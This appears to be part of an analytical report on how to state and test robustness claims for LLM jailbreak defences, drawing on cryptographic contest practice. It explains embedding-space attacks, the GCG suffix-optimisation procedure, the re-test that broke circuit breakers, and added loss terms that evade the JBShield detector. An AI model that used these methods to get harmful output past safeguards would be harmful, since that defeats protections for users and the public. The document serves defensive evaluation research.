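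However, the most successful attack on the protected Mistral was PAIR, which needs only black-box access. A white-box attacker can run PAIR too, so their true success rate was at least 23.3%, whatever the embedding attack achieved. Carlini and colleagues treat gradient-based attacks doing worse than gradient-free ones as a sign of gradient masking. Their advice concerned image classifiers, but it would have been apt here, as other researchers later refuted the embedding result.

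Zou and colleagues extended the method to images and to agents, models that can take actions through software. On a version of Mistral that accepts images, the method reduced the success rate of an attack that altered the picture from 91.0% of requests to 14.3%. On Llama acting as an agent, it reduced the success rate of forcing the model to begin with a call to a particular tool from 82% of harmful requests to 14%. The image test came closest to a cryptographic claim, because it capped the change in each pixel at 32/255 of its range and the attack at 1,000 steps.

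The protected models kept most of their abilities. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to instructions out of ten, Llama fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Its average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. The loss was slightly larger on one of the six, the common-sense test HellaSwag, where both models dropped about two points.

### Restating the results as one claim

A better attack wouldn't make these measurements false. A public round would need to test the broader claim that Zou and colleagues drew from them, that circuit breakers withstand "powerful unseen attacks", and it's unclear what would refute that claim. They restricted it to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message. But they described attacks on the embeddings both as a stand-in for the worst case and as "unrealistically strong", so readers could reasonably disagree about whether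 a successful attack of this kind would refute the claim.

A refutable version for Llama might be that *an attacker with the stated access, inputs and budget will get harmful answers to at most 15% of the listed requests, from a model that is still useful*. The table specifies the terms. The numerical limits in its last column are illustrative, and Zou and colleagues did not propose them.

| Field | Reported in 2024 | Specified in the claim |
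|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | One published file, identified by its checksum |
| Access | Different for each attack | Weights, code and full knowledge of the method |
| Permitted inputs | Different for each attack | One user message, as tokens or as any embedding vectors; the attacker may also write the start of the answer |
| Budget | Separate settings for each attack | One hour on one A100 graphics card per request |
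| List of requests | A selection from HarmBench | A fixed list that the designers did not use for training or tuning |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier, with checks by hand | A named version of the classifier, with written rules for overruling it |
| Threshold | 9.6% for the embedding attack | At most 15% of requests |
| Usefulness | MT-Bench 8.00; tests 68.3; refused 6.2% of harmless requests | MT-Bench at least 7.9; tests at least 68; refuses at most 7% |

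Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack must stay within the stated limits to count as a break. If someone defeated this model over a ten-message conversation, users would want to know, but that would not refute the claim. The limits on inputs also rule out changing the weights or internal states. Otherwise an attacker could retrain the model to be harmful, which is probably what a real criminal with a copy would do. The white-box claim is therefore most informative as a worst case for a developer who plans to use the same defence on a model whose weights stay private.

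A robustness claim should include what the attacker knows in its description of the attacker's access. Zou and colleagues also built a detector that reads the model's internal states and stops any answer that looks harmful. On Llama, attacks on the better version of the detector had an average success rate of 6.8% over five tests, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. But they cautioned that the attacks had not taken the detector into account, so a claim based on the 6.8% would have to assume an attacker who did not know about the detector, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle.

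A forgery on any new message breaks a signature scheme, so a security claim about the scheme doesn't need a list of test messages. No one can define every harmful request that precisely, so a claim about an LLM defence has to use a finite list instead, and the defence may do well on that list because its training data resembled it. Zou and colleagues guarded against this by discarding training examples whose wording was too close to HarmBench's. The judge matters as much as the list, because an error in judging can produce a false break or hide a real one.

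The 15% threshold corresponds to the cryptographer's limit on the probability of success but is far looser. In the Diffie-Hellman example, the permitted advantage shrinks towards zero as n grows, whereas 15% of requests is a substantial failure rate. A designer who claimed 10% would have almost no margin over the measured 9.6%, while a claim of 90% would be safe but worthless. NIST advised its submitters to be somewhat conservative, especially where the best attacks had recently improved or were poorly understood, and both conditions apply to LLMs. The hour of computing is harder to justify than the threshold, because no key length or similar number determines how much computing an attack should need.

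Developers already have something like this form for their own use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* with a template that, according to AISI, turns the principles into a list of concrete questions to help developers assess their safeguards and present the results to outside evaluators. A claim for a public round would also have to specify exactly what strangers must do to prove the developer wrong. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

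### Why the claim must include usefulness

A model that refused everything would satisfy every field in the table except the last. Real defences can also make a model refuse more harmless requests without their designers noticing. Zou and colleagues checked for this by giving their models 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With circuit breakers added, Llama's refusals rose from 11 requests (2.2%) to 31 (6.2%), and Mistral's rose from 2.0% to 3.4%. For someone deciding whether to add circuit breakers to Llama, the near tripling of its refusals is more relevant than the comparison Zou and colleagues made with Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time that refused 20.6%.

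A model with circuit breakers may respond with gibberish instead of a polite refusal, so searching for stock refusal phrases would miss some failures. Zou and colleagues also measured how improbable the text was, which helps identify gibberish.

Cryptographers don't need such a field, because they can require a cipher to work every time. A function that turned every message into a row of zeros would keep messages perfectly secret, but it wouldn't qualify for CAESAR, whose rules required that anyone with the key could recover the message from the ciphertext and the accompanying data. Cryptographers can quickly catch a cipher that fails to do this by running it on test values. They do trade security against speed, but a slower cipher still decrypts the whole message. The designer of an LLM defence can make a model more secure by letting its answers get worse, and no test can establish that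 the model answers every harmless question as well as before.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues ask for a defence's accuracy when it is not under attack. If a defence rejects suspicious inputs, they also recommend plotting how many legitimate inputs it rejects as it becomes stricter. GovAI wants developers to report how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. If the claim doesn't set a minimum level of usefulness, a team could win a public round by submitting the model that refuses most often.

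### Publishing weights, code or an interface

The developer's choice of access determines what attackers can test. If the developer releases the weights, attackers have white-box access to the model named in the claim, can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and can reproduce one another's results. The developer cannot reverse the release, but no other option allows a full test of the claim about embedding vectors.

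If the developer publishes only the code and training data, attackers have to train their own copy. For circuit breakers this takes little compute, and it lets them test whether the method works on other models too. But training involves random choices, so the copy will differ from the original, and the developer can always reply that the copy was faulty. For more complicated defences, rebuilding may take up most of the effort. In one study of defences for image classifiers that Carlini and colleagues cite, the researchers spent five times as long reimplementing the defences as evaluating them. The guide therefore recommends releasing both the code and the exact model tested.

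An interface suits developers who want to keep their weights private. It lets attackers test the whole product, including any filters around the model, under conditions close to a real user's. But the developer can limit the attackers' queries, block their accounts or change the model without telling them. If nobody breaks the system, the defence may be strong, or the attackers may have run out of attempts. A developer who offers only an interface should therefore claim only black-box robustness.

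Test values, meaning ordinary prompts with their expected answers, would be useful in all three cases. A checksum confirms that two people have the same file of weights, but not that they are running it the same way. Test values would reveal a missing system prompt or a badly configured filter. The answers might not match exactly, since the same model can produce slightly different results on different hardware.

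### Freezing the model during a round

NIST let teams amend their packages after the submission deadline only at set times, according to its *Requirements for the Submission Packages*. It allowed no changes during the first phase, which it planned to last 12 to 18 months, partly because it lacked resources and partly "to avoid moving evaluation targets", as its *Evaluation Process* explains. Teams had to justify any tweaks before the second phase, and NIST would reject a change large enough to require a major re-evaluation. CAESAR required a version number in each cipher's name so that nobody would confuse an attack on one version with an attack on the next.

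NIST still works this way. In May 2026 it posted *Guidelines for tweaks for the Onramp Round 3 Candidates* (2026) for the teams in its contest for additional signature schemes. The teams had until 14 August to submit changes and a short document listing them. NIST warned that a significant change might be a sign that a scheme was not mature enough to standardise.

LLM developers are used to doing the opposite, because a responsible developer tries to block a reported jailbreak quickly. In a contest, this would make the results hard to interpret. Suppose ten attackers each find a different jailbreak, and the developer blocks each one as it arrives. By the end, none of the ten works and the model appears to have survived, although every attacker succeeded against the version they were given. The blocks may also be so narrow that a small change in wording would get around them, but attackers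 who have already reported a success have little reason to come back and test them.

The freeze has to cover everything that affects the result, including the system prompt, the filters, the settings that control randomness, the list of requests and the judge. To avoid leaving the public exposed, a developer can freeze a copy for the contest and keep repairing the product its customers use, provided that it submits the repaired version to the next round as a new entry with a new version number.

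## Attacking with gradients in the continuous embedding space

In an embedding space attack, an attacker who has a model's weights skips the tokenizer and optimises the vectors that enter the first layer. Zou and colleagues included this attack in their tests of circuit breakers and reported success rates of 15.7% on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama. Later the same year, two other researchers raised both figures to 100%. They could do so partly because someone attacking a language model can usually tell whether a failed attempt came close, while someone guessing a cipher's key normally can't.

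### From strings to points in space

A prompt of n tokens from a vocabulary V is one of |V|^n possible strings. The model replaces each token with a vector of d numbers, so the prompt becomes a point in R^(n×d), the space of all lists of n × d real numbers. A twenty-token prompt to gpt-oss becomes 20 × 2,880 = 57,600 numbers. Typed prompts occupy isolated points in this space, but an attacker who has the weights can also use all the points between them.

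To choose among them, the attacker needs a score. Most attacks pick a target y, usually the opening words of an answer that agrees to the request, and define a loss:

L(e) = −log p(y | q, e)

Here q is the request, e is the set of vectors the attacker adds after it, and p is the probability that the model begins its answer with y. The loss is about 9.2 (using natural logarithms) when p is 1 in 10,000, and about 0.7 when p is one half. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for targeting only the opening of the answer. Many different answers would satisfy a harmful request, so there is no single text to aim for, and a model that has started by agreeing tends to carry on.

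The gradient of the loss is a list of 57,600 slopes, one for each number in e, which show how fast the loss would rise if that number increased. Developers train models with software that computes such slopes, and it can produce all of them in one backward pass through the model. The attacker then moves every number in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, write the step as

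e_(t+1) = e_t − α · sign(∇L(e_t))

where α is the step size and the sign function keeps the direction of each slope but discards its steepness. Suppose that two of the slopes are 0.002 and −5, and that α is 0.1. The first number falls by 0.1 and the second rises by 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent, which multiplies each slope by α, would lower the first by only 0.0002 and raise the second by 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues tried five optimisation methods and found the signed version the most stable. Because they wanted to know the worst a model could do, they set no limit on how far the vectors could move.

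Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open models of about 7 billion parameters each. When they optimised vectors for one request at a time, the model produced the target opening after nine steps on average, which they describe as four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks with real tokens. When they also collected answers repeatedly during the attack, they succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests for every model. These figures may somewhat overstate the attack's success, since they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success and did not check whether the answers were correct. But on Llama 2, lower losses were associated with more toxic answers, so the loss seems to measure something close to what an attacker wants.

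### Guided search and key search

Someone testing AES keys learns only whether a guess is right, and gets no score showing how close it was or which bit to change. In a good cipher, changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the ciphertext, so a key with 127 of its 128 bits right decrypts a message into noise, just as a completely wrong key does.

A combination lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations. If each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, a thief would need at most 60 tries. The gradient of a language model's loss gives an attacker a similar but less reliable clue, because the best token at one position depends on the tokens at the others.

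The attack that made this practical with real tokens is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from the 2023 paper by Zou, Wang and colleagues. (Andy Zou was later the first author of the circuit breakers paper, so he has worked on both sides.) GCG is a discrete attack, meaning that its result must be a sequence of real tokens. It adds a suffix of 20 tokens to the request and improves the suffix as follows:

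1. Compute the gradient with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising replacements at each position, or 5,120 in total.
3. Draw 512 of these at random and run the model to find the exact loss for each.
4. Make the one replacement that gives the lowest loss, and start again.

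Zou, Wang and colleagues ran 500 such steps. Their main targets were Llama 2 and Vicuna, which have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That gives 32,000^20, or about 2^299, possible 20-token suffixes. GCG evaluated 500 × 512 = 256,000 of them, or about 2^18. If a search for a single key tried the same share of the possible keys, it would have a 1 in 2^281 chance of success. GCG found a working suffix for 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna and 56 of 100 on Llama 2.

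Gradient guidance explains part of this. The other reason is that many suffixes work, whereas a key search usually has one right answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues ran GCG from different random starting points and found different suffixes, each of which worked on many requests.

It is hard to say how much each factor contributes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) compared GCG with random suffixes and found that random suffixes did not account for GCG's success, but it allowed only one per request, so the comparison can't separate the effect of good guidance from that of many attempts. A more informative experiment in the same paper replaced the exact gradient with a prediction made from one of the model's internal layers, and the success rates stayed about the same. An attacker apparently needs only an approximate gradient, provided they then measure each candidate's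 loss exactly.

The size of the search space is therefore a poor guide to security. A 40-token suffix has about 2^599 possible values. If it were a key, the extra length would greatly help the defender, but the attacker chooses the suffix's length, and more positions can mean more ways to lower the loss. In the embedding attacks by Schwinn and colleagues, adding vectors raised the share of Llama 2's first answers that were successful attacks, but made no considerable difference on the other three models.

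### Leaky ciphers and nearly continuous inputs

The contrast with key search is fair only for brute force, the crudest attack on a cipher. Cryptanalysts spend most of their time looking for partial information. Timing attacks on AES let an attacker work out the key piece by piece. Lattice reduction is also gradual, because each shorter vector helps find the next.

A cryptographer who finds that a nearly right key gives a recognisable output will treat this as a flaw and change the cipher, perhaps by adding rounds. The designer of a language model can't remove the gradient in the same way, because developers train models by gradient descent, which works only if small changes to the weights have gradual effects on the loss. An attacker can continue the same calculation back to the input to get the gradient for the embedding vectors. A developer can withhold the weights, but anyone who has them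 can compute this gradient.

The other qualification is that pictures and sound do not confine users to isolated points as typing does. Carlini and colleagues class images and audio as mostly continuous and language as inherently discrete. A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels contains 270,000 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. Rounding an optimised value to the nearest level moves it by at most 1/510 of its range, which will rarely spoil an attack. If a model accepts pictures, an attacker can therefore submit something very close to a continuous attack by uploading one. They still need a source of gradients, such as a similar open model.

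### Re-testing circuit breakers

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected at the outset that success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% were too low, because in other fields attacks that can change a continuous input without limit should succeed every time. In their guide, Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to image classifiers, since an attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. They conclude that if an unlimited attack fails, someone is applying it incorrectly.

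Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that the argument is weaker for language models. A picture of a dog certainly exists, but a model may not contain a particular piece of dangerous information, in which case no input would make the model produce it. Still, when attacked, the unprotected versions of both models had answered most of the harmful requests, and circuit breakers are meant to disrupt a model's harmful representations, not to erase its knowledge.

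Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to the attack:

- **The optimiser.** They found that the original attack, which used ordinary gradient descent, was very sensitive to the step size. They switched to signed steps and left the step size as it was.
- **The starting point.** The original attack began from the embeddings of a row of x's. Schwinn and Geisler noticed that a model would produce the target opening and then continue with more x's. They started from a meaningful instruction instead, and used the first one they tried.
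- **The number of answers.** They collected 20 answers to each request in the course of the attack and counted the request as a success if any of them was harmful.

They otherwise kept the original code, protected models and judge, which was the HarmBench classifier. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
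|---|---|---|
| Original test | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100 | 100 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison with the original test, because the first two changes required no extra computation. Its result would also have refuted the illustrative claim that an attacker will succeed on at most 15% of requests, provided each attack took no more than the permitted hour.

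The last row combines a better attack with more attempts, and more attempts alone raise a success rate counted by request. If each answer has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent answers succeeds is 98.8%. Repetition can achieve a lot even without gradients. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of their questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. Their best embedding attack recovered 30.9%, but sampling 100 answers to each question without any attack recovered 27.8%. The 100% is a legitimate result because a real attacker can also ask again, but it is not due to the optimiser alone.

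Repetition also magnifies any mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly counted one harmless answer in twenty as harmful, then 20 harmless answers per request would produce at least one false success for about 64% of requests. Schwinn and Geisler therefore checked 20 randomly chosen answers by hand for both models. They found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, although other answers to the same request had broken the model. Among 20 answers that the judge had counted as harmless, three were harmful. They concluded that the judge had probably not inflated the success rate. The samples are small, but the errors mostly made the defence look stronger, and a few false successes would not bring the rate close to 9.6%.

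The re-test took little effort because Zou and colleagues had released their code and trained models, and they also helped with the evaluation. It covered only the two text models and not the version that accepts pictures, although a continuous attack is easiest to deliver through pictures.

### How a badly tuned attack makes a defence look strong

Gradient descent can miss a solution that exists. Suppose the loss is x², which is lowest at x = 0, and an attacker starts at x = 1 and takes 100 steps. With a step size of 0.1, the attacker ends up almost exactly at zero. With 0.001, they reach only 0.82. With 1.1, they overshoot by more each time and finish about 83 million away. An evaluator who tried only 0.001 or 1.1 would report that the attack had failed, and might credit the defence. In a space of 57,600 dimensions, nobody knows in advance where the low points are, so the mistake is much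 harder to notice.

A defence can also cause the failure by masking the gradient. Carlini and colleagues describe several ways designers do this, often by accident. A layer that rounds its input to a few fixed values has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives no direction. A layer that adds random noise gives a different direction each time. The standard remedy for rounding is to keep it when running the model forwards but leave it out when computing the gradient. For noise, it is to average the gradient over many draws. An attacker can also build the attack on an undefended copy of the model and test whether it works on the defended one.

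It is unclear whether circuit breakers mask gradients in this sense. The original attack worked well on the unprotected models, but the same settings mostly failed after circuit breaker training. Zou and colleagues noticed that representations often became much larger once the circuit breakers took effect, which could have changed the steepness of the loss enough to disrupt an attack with a fixed step size. Signed steps would have fixed this because they ignore steepness. Schwinn and Geisler did not test this explanation, and they reported the new optimiser and the new starting point together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

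The row of x's failed in a different way. The optimiser lowered the loss and the model began its answer as the attacker wanted, but the rest of the answer was worthless. An evaluator who looked only at the loss would have thought the attack was working. Looking only at the success rate would have made the defence seem effective. Reading some of the failed answers revealed the problem.

To catch such errors, Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to double the number of steps and confirm that the success rate doesn't rise, to start from several random points, and to report every setting and how they chose it. Different settings can change the success rate by an order of magnitude. The researchers also point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so evaluators have little reason to stop early.

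Later work on similar defences has put some of this into practice. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, tested embedding attacks in a range of configurations instead of relying on one. They also proposed a successor to circuit breakers. Nothing in the original loss keeps harmful representations apart from harmless ones. The new method uses a triplet loss:

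max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is a distance, a is the representation that training is adjusting, p is one it should resemble, and n is one it should not. The loss reaches zero only when a is closer to p than to n by at least the margin m. For harmful text, p is the average of the model's new harmful representations and n is the text's representation before training, so training gathers harmful representations in a new place. A matching loss keeps harmless representations away from that place. During training, a small attack module between two layers searches for harmful representations that the defence does not cover.

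Simko and colleagues report that their method reduced the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B from 29% to 5%. This is an improvement under the attacks they ran, but their problem statement allows the attacker to use any embedding input. By Schwinn and Geisler's reasoning, a rate of 5% should therefore raise the same suspicion as 9.6% did. The designers again tested their own defence, and an outsider might well find settings that they missed.

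Tuning the optimiser also helps little if the loss is wrong for the defence. JBShield, for example, measures two signals in a model's internal states, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only when both are high. Its designers reported a 0% success rate for GCG-based attacks on Llama 3 8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) added terms to GCG's loss that weakened the toxic signal and the model's tendency to refuse. The jailbreak signal stayed high, but that alone doesn't trigger the detector. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest. A contest that supplied attackers with a ready-made loss would have missed this weakness.

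### What the re-test means for open and closed models

Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded on every request for Llama 2, Vicuna and an earlier version of Mistral, none of which had circuit breakers. The success rate therefore can't show whether circuit breakers made the attack any harder. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators of unlimited attacks report how far the input had to move, since the success rate should always be 100%. Schwinn and Geisler did not report this distance, and it's unclear whether it would mean much for a language model. In the earlier study, Schwinn and colleagues noted that they had not explored whether the size of the change was related to the model's robustness.

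Embedding attacks are a real threat to models with open weights because anyone with suitable hardware can run one in private, without an account that the developer could block. The same person could also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2. They optimised one universal set of vectors on 130 harmful requests, then tested it on the rest of the collection. Retraining for 50 steps gave a success rate of 88.8%. The universal vectors matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90, using a quarter of the memory and no examples of harmful answers. The attack therefore needs fewer resources than retraining, which was already undemanding. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should assume that circuit breakers won't stop a determined person who has the file.

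A closed interface doesn't accept vectors, so nobody can carry out this attack through it. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks unrealistically strong for closed models but recommend using them on such models as a sanity check. A success shows that the model can still produce harmful answers if something puts it in the right state, but it doesn't establish that any typed prompt can do so. *Training with Honeypots* (2026), which adapts circuit breakers into a new defence, warns that training might teach a model to shift or disguise its harmful representations without making the harmful text much less likely.

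The check was still useful here. Zou and colleagues had presented the low figures for embedding attacks as evidence about the worst case, so a reader could reasonably have inferred that weaker attackers would fail too. The re-test removed the basis for that inference. Nasr and colleagues later used reinforcement learning on ordinary text to show that weaker attackers could succeed, which the re-test had not shown.

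### Turning vectors back into tokens

Optimising embedding vectors on an open model and then replacing each with the vector of the nearest real token usually fails as an attack on a closed model, because the nearest token is likely to be far from the optimised vector. Even if each of the 2,880 numbers in a gpt-oss vector could take only two values, there would be 2^2880 possible vectors, and the vocabulary would supply about 2^18 of them.

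*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes such a failure. A single optimised vector can keep a reasoning model from ever finishing its answer, but the attack stops working once an attacker converts the vector into text, because the vector is often farther from real tokens than the attack can tolerate.

Another approach keeps the problem continuous but tries to end up at real tokens. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) explains that gradients can't pass through a choice between tokens, because nothing lies halfway between choosing one and choosing another, and describes a common solution. The attacker gives every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and feeds the model the weighted average of their vectors. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the attacker gradually forces them towards a single token. However, the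 model may respond to a mixture differently from how it responds to any single token in it, so a blend of 60% of one token and 40% of another can have a low loss even if both tokens have a high loss on their own.

Zou, Wang and colleagues compared two continuous methods with two that swap real tokens. The task was to make the model output an exact harmful string, and each method optimised 20 tokens for 500 steps. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

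| Method | How it handles tokens | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | Optimises mixtures of tokens | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | Optimises vectors and rounds them to real tokens | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | Swaps real tokens at one position chosen in advance | 25 | 3 |
| GCG | Swaps real tokens at whichever position helps most | 88 | 57 |

GCG does better than the continuous methods because it uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then measures the loss on real text. It has to measure the loss because the gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt is more surprising, since both evaluate the same number of candidates at each step and differ almost only in how they choose the position to change. An evaluator who had tried only AutoPrompt on Llama 2 would have reported a success rate of 3% and might have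 called the model robust.

When someone types the result of a discrete attack as text, the tokenizer may not split it back into the same tokens. If the attack produces "un" followed by "til", for example, the tokenizer may encode the text as the single token "until", which has a different vector. Careful attackers exclude such sequences from the search.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on text unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model. They generally recommended methods that work directly with text. They broke twelve defences but used gradients on only one, a protective prompt called RPO. The gradient attack, GCG, succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, slightly less often than their reinforcement learning attack.

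Discrete gradient attacks have improved since then. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and had them repeatedly write and test new optimisation algorithms, rather than prompts. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that checks messages for other models and labels them safe or unsafe. The best published method fooled it on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, and the best new one on 80%. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The success rate against it rose from 82% to 100%, although the agents had developed the best algorithm by trying to make smaller, unrelated models output randomly chosen tokens.

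The improvement came mostly from recombining parts of existing attacks and tuning their settings. An agent's sixth attempt already beat the best result from a standard tuning program, which ran 100 trials of each of 25 published methods. *Claudini* therefore proposes that every new defence should face at least this kind of automated attack by agents. That seems reasonable for a contest with published weights, since the organisers could run the agents themselves before any human attacker joined. It would also have made a badly chosen step size easier to notice.

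These attacks all need the weights of some model, but not always those of the model under attack. Zou, Wang and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models and tried them on closed ones. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, they got harmful answers to 86.6% of 388 requests from GPT-3.5, 46.9% from GPT-4 and 2.1% from Claude 2. Running the optimiser for longer eventually made the suffixes less effective on other models, apparently because they had become too specialised. All three closed models are now old, and the success rates varied too much between them for anyone to have relied on the method. But a suffix made of real tokens can be pasted into another company's chat window. An optimised vector can't be transferred this way because it has no meaning outside the model that produced it.

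## Setting the attack budget without a security parameter

The illustrative claim for circuit breakers allowed the attacker one hour on one graphics card per request, but ten minutes or ten days would have been as easy to justify. Cryptographers can choose an attack budget more easily because they know roughly how the computation needed for the best attack depends on a security parameter such as key length.

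### What a security parameter does

Increasing a useful security parameter makes the attacker's work grow much faster than the user's. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES raises the number of rounds from 10 to 14, so encrypting a message takes about 40% more work, while trying every key takes 2^128 times as much.

RSA offers worse terms, but they still heavily favour the defender. An RSA public key includes a number N that is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. The fastest known method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, has a running time that grows roughly as

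exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

Doubling the length of N from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes signing about eight times slower, if the software uses simple arithmetic, and the sieve about a billion times slower. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it is better for comparing two key lengths than for estimating the work needed to break either one. NIST, which rounds to a few standard levels, rates 1,024-bit RSA at 80 bits of security and 2,048-bit RSA at 112.

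When somebody finds a faster attack, users can often restore the lost security by switching to longer keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, made it easier to forge signatures with 1,024-bit keys and found a more efficient way to factor them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Switching to longer keys works only if the new attack still gets much harder as keys grow, which it did not for SIKE, and if the larger keys are practical to use, which HAWK's designers doubted.

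### Extrapolating from the RSA challenge

In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of numbers, each the product of two primes, and offered cash to anyone who could factor them. The smallest, with 100 digits, was factored in about two weeks. The company later offered prizes of up to $200,000 and extended the list to 2,048 bits. The prizes ended long ago, but researchers still use the numbers to measure progress. Anyone can check a solution by multiplying the two primes, and each record helps outsiders estimate how much computation it would take to factor numbers that no one can factor yet.

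Two records fell in September 2026. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 260 digits, or 862 bits. He estimated that the work took 13.5 GPU-years, meaning years of computing on one graphics card, worth about $400,000 at market prices. According to *New RSA number factored*, a key of that length has a security level of about 74 bits. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude and published the two primes (Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*). Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics cards, and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

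The last column of the table applies the sieve formula to each length.

| Number | Length in bits | Factored | Reported computation | Predicted difficulty (RSA-896 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | 2009 | | 0.02 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 2,700 processor core-years | 0.15 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years | 0.39 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 30 GPU-years | 1 |
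| 1,024-bit key | 1,024 | Not publicly | | 30 |
| 2,048-bit key | 2,048 | Not publicly | | 3.5 × 10^10 |

The figure for RSA-250 comes from *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) and measures work on ordinary processors, so it isn't directly comparable with GPU-years. The two records from 2026 are easier to compare. The formula predicts that RSA-896 takes 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the reported computation was 2.2 times as much, which is a good match for two separate projects.

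By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key would take about 900 GPU-years, or $27 million at the price Lu used. A large company could afford that. A 2,048-bit key would take about a trillion GPU-years, so Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers it out of reach of ordinary computers. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the record, the new results came from faster engineering, not new mathematics. The extrapolation assumes that attackers keep using the same algorithm, and DeepMind's work may already have made the 1,024-bit estimate too high.

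Nobody can publish a comparable list for an LLM defence, because it would need a series of defended models, each harder to attack than the last by a known factor, and no designer knows how to build such a series. The organisers of a public round therefore have to choose a unit for the attack budget and then set its size.

### Queries, computation, money and expert time

Queries are easy to count, and a company that sells access to a model can see them, but they can require very different amounts of computation. An attack that wraps a request in a ready-made role-play runs the model once per query, while a single step of GCG runs it on hundreds of candidate suffixes.

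Measuring computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs) accounts for this difference. Running a model with P parameters on L tokens takes about 2PL FLOPs, so an 8-billion-parameter model that writes 250 tokens performs about 4 × 10^12 operations, or 4 TFLOPs. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) prefer FLOPs to time because hardware and software can change an attack's running time by orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that FLOPs don't measure memory use or delays. Outsiders also can't calculate FLOPs for a closed model whose size is secret.

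Money is closest to what a real attacker cares about, but prices vary between attackers and over time. Lu's $400,000 is a market price, but he paid far less because he ran the job on capacity that his company could not otherwise use.

Expert time is the hardest part of the attack budget to record and may matter most. The researcher in charge of Anthropic's attack on HAWK was not a lattice specialist and left most of the work to Claude. A budget of "one expert for a week" can therefore cover much more than it did before AI agents could do this kind of work.

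An expert also has to do much of the work only once. Suppose an expert whose time is worth $100 an hour spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak, and each use costs one cent. The first harmful answer costs about $4,000, but if people use the jailbreak 10,000 times, the average cost per answer falls to 41 cents. Cryptographers make a similar distinction between attacking one key and attacking many. Finding ten AES-128 keys takes ten times as much work as finding one, but breaking 100 elliptic-curve keys together takes only ten times as much work as breaking one. A universal jailbreak is much worse for the defender than either case, because almost all the work comes before the first use.

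No single unit covers an attacker's queries, computing time, spending and hours of work. A round could cap the first two, which organisers can check, and require every successful team to report the other two.

### Risk-compute curves

A success rate at one budget doesn't show how quickly the attack succeeded. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies at once and the other on the tenth attempt, but with a budget of ten attempts the attack has a success rate of 100% on both. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose plotting risk against computation instead.

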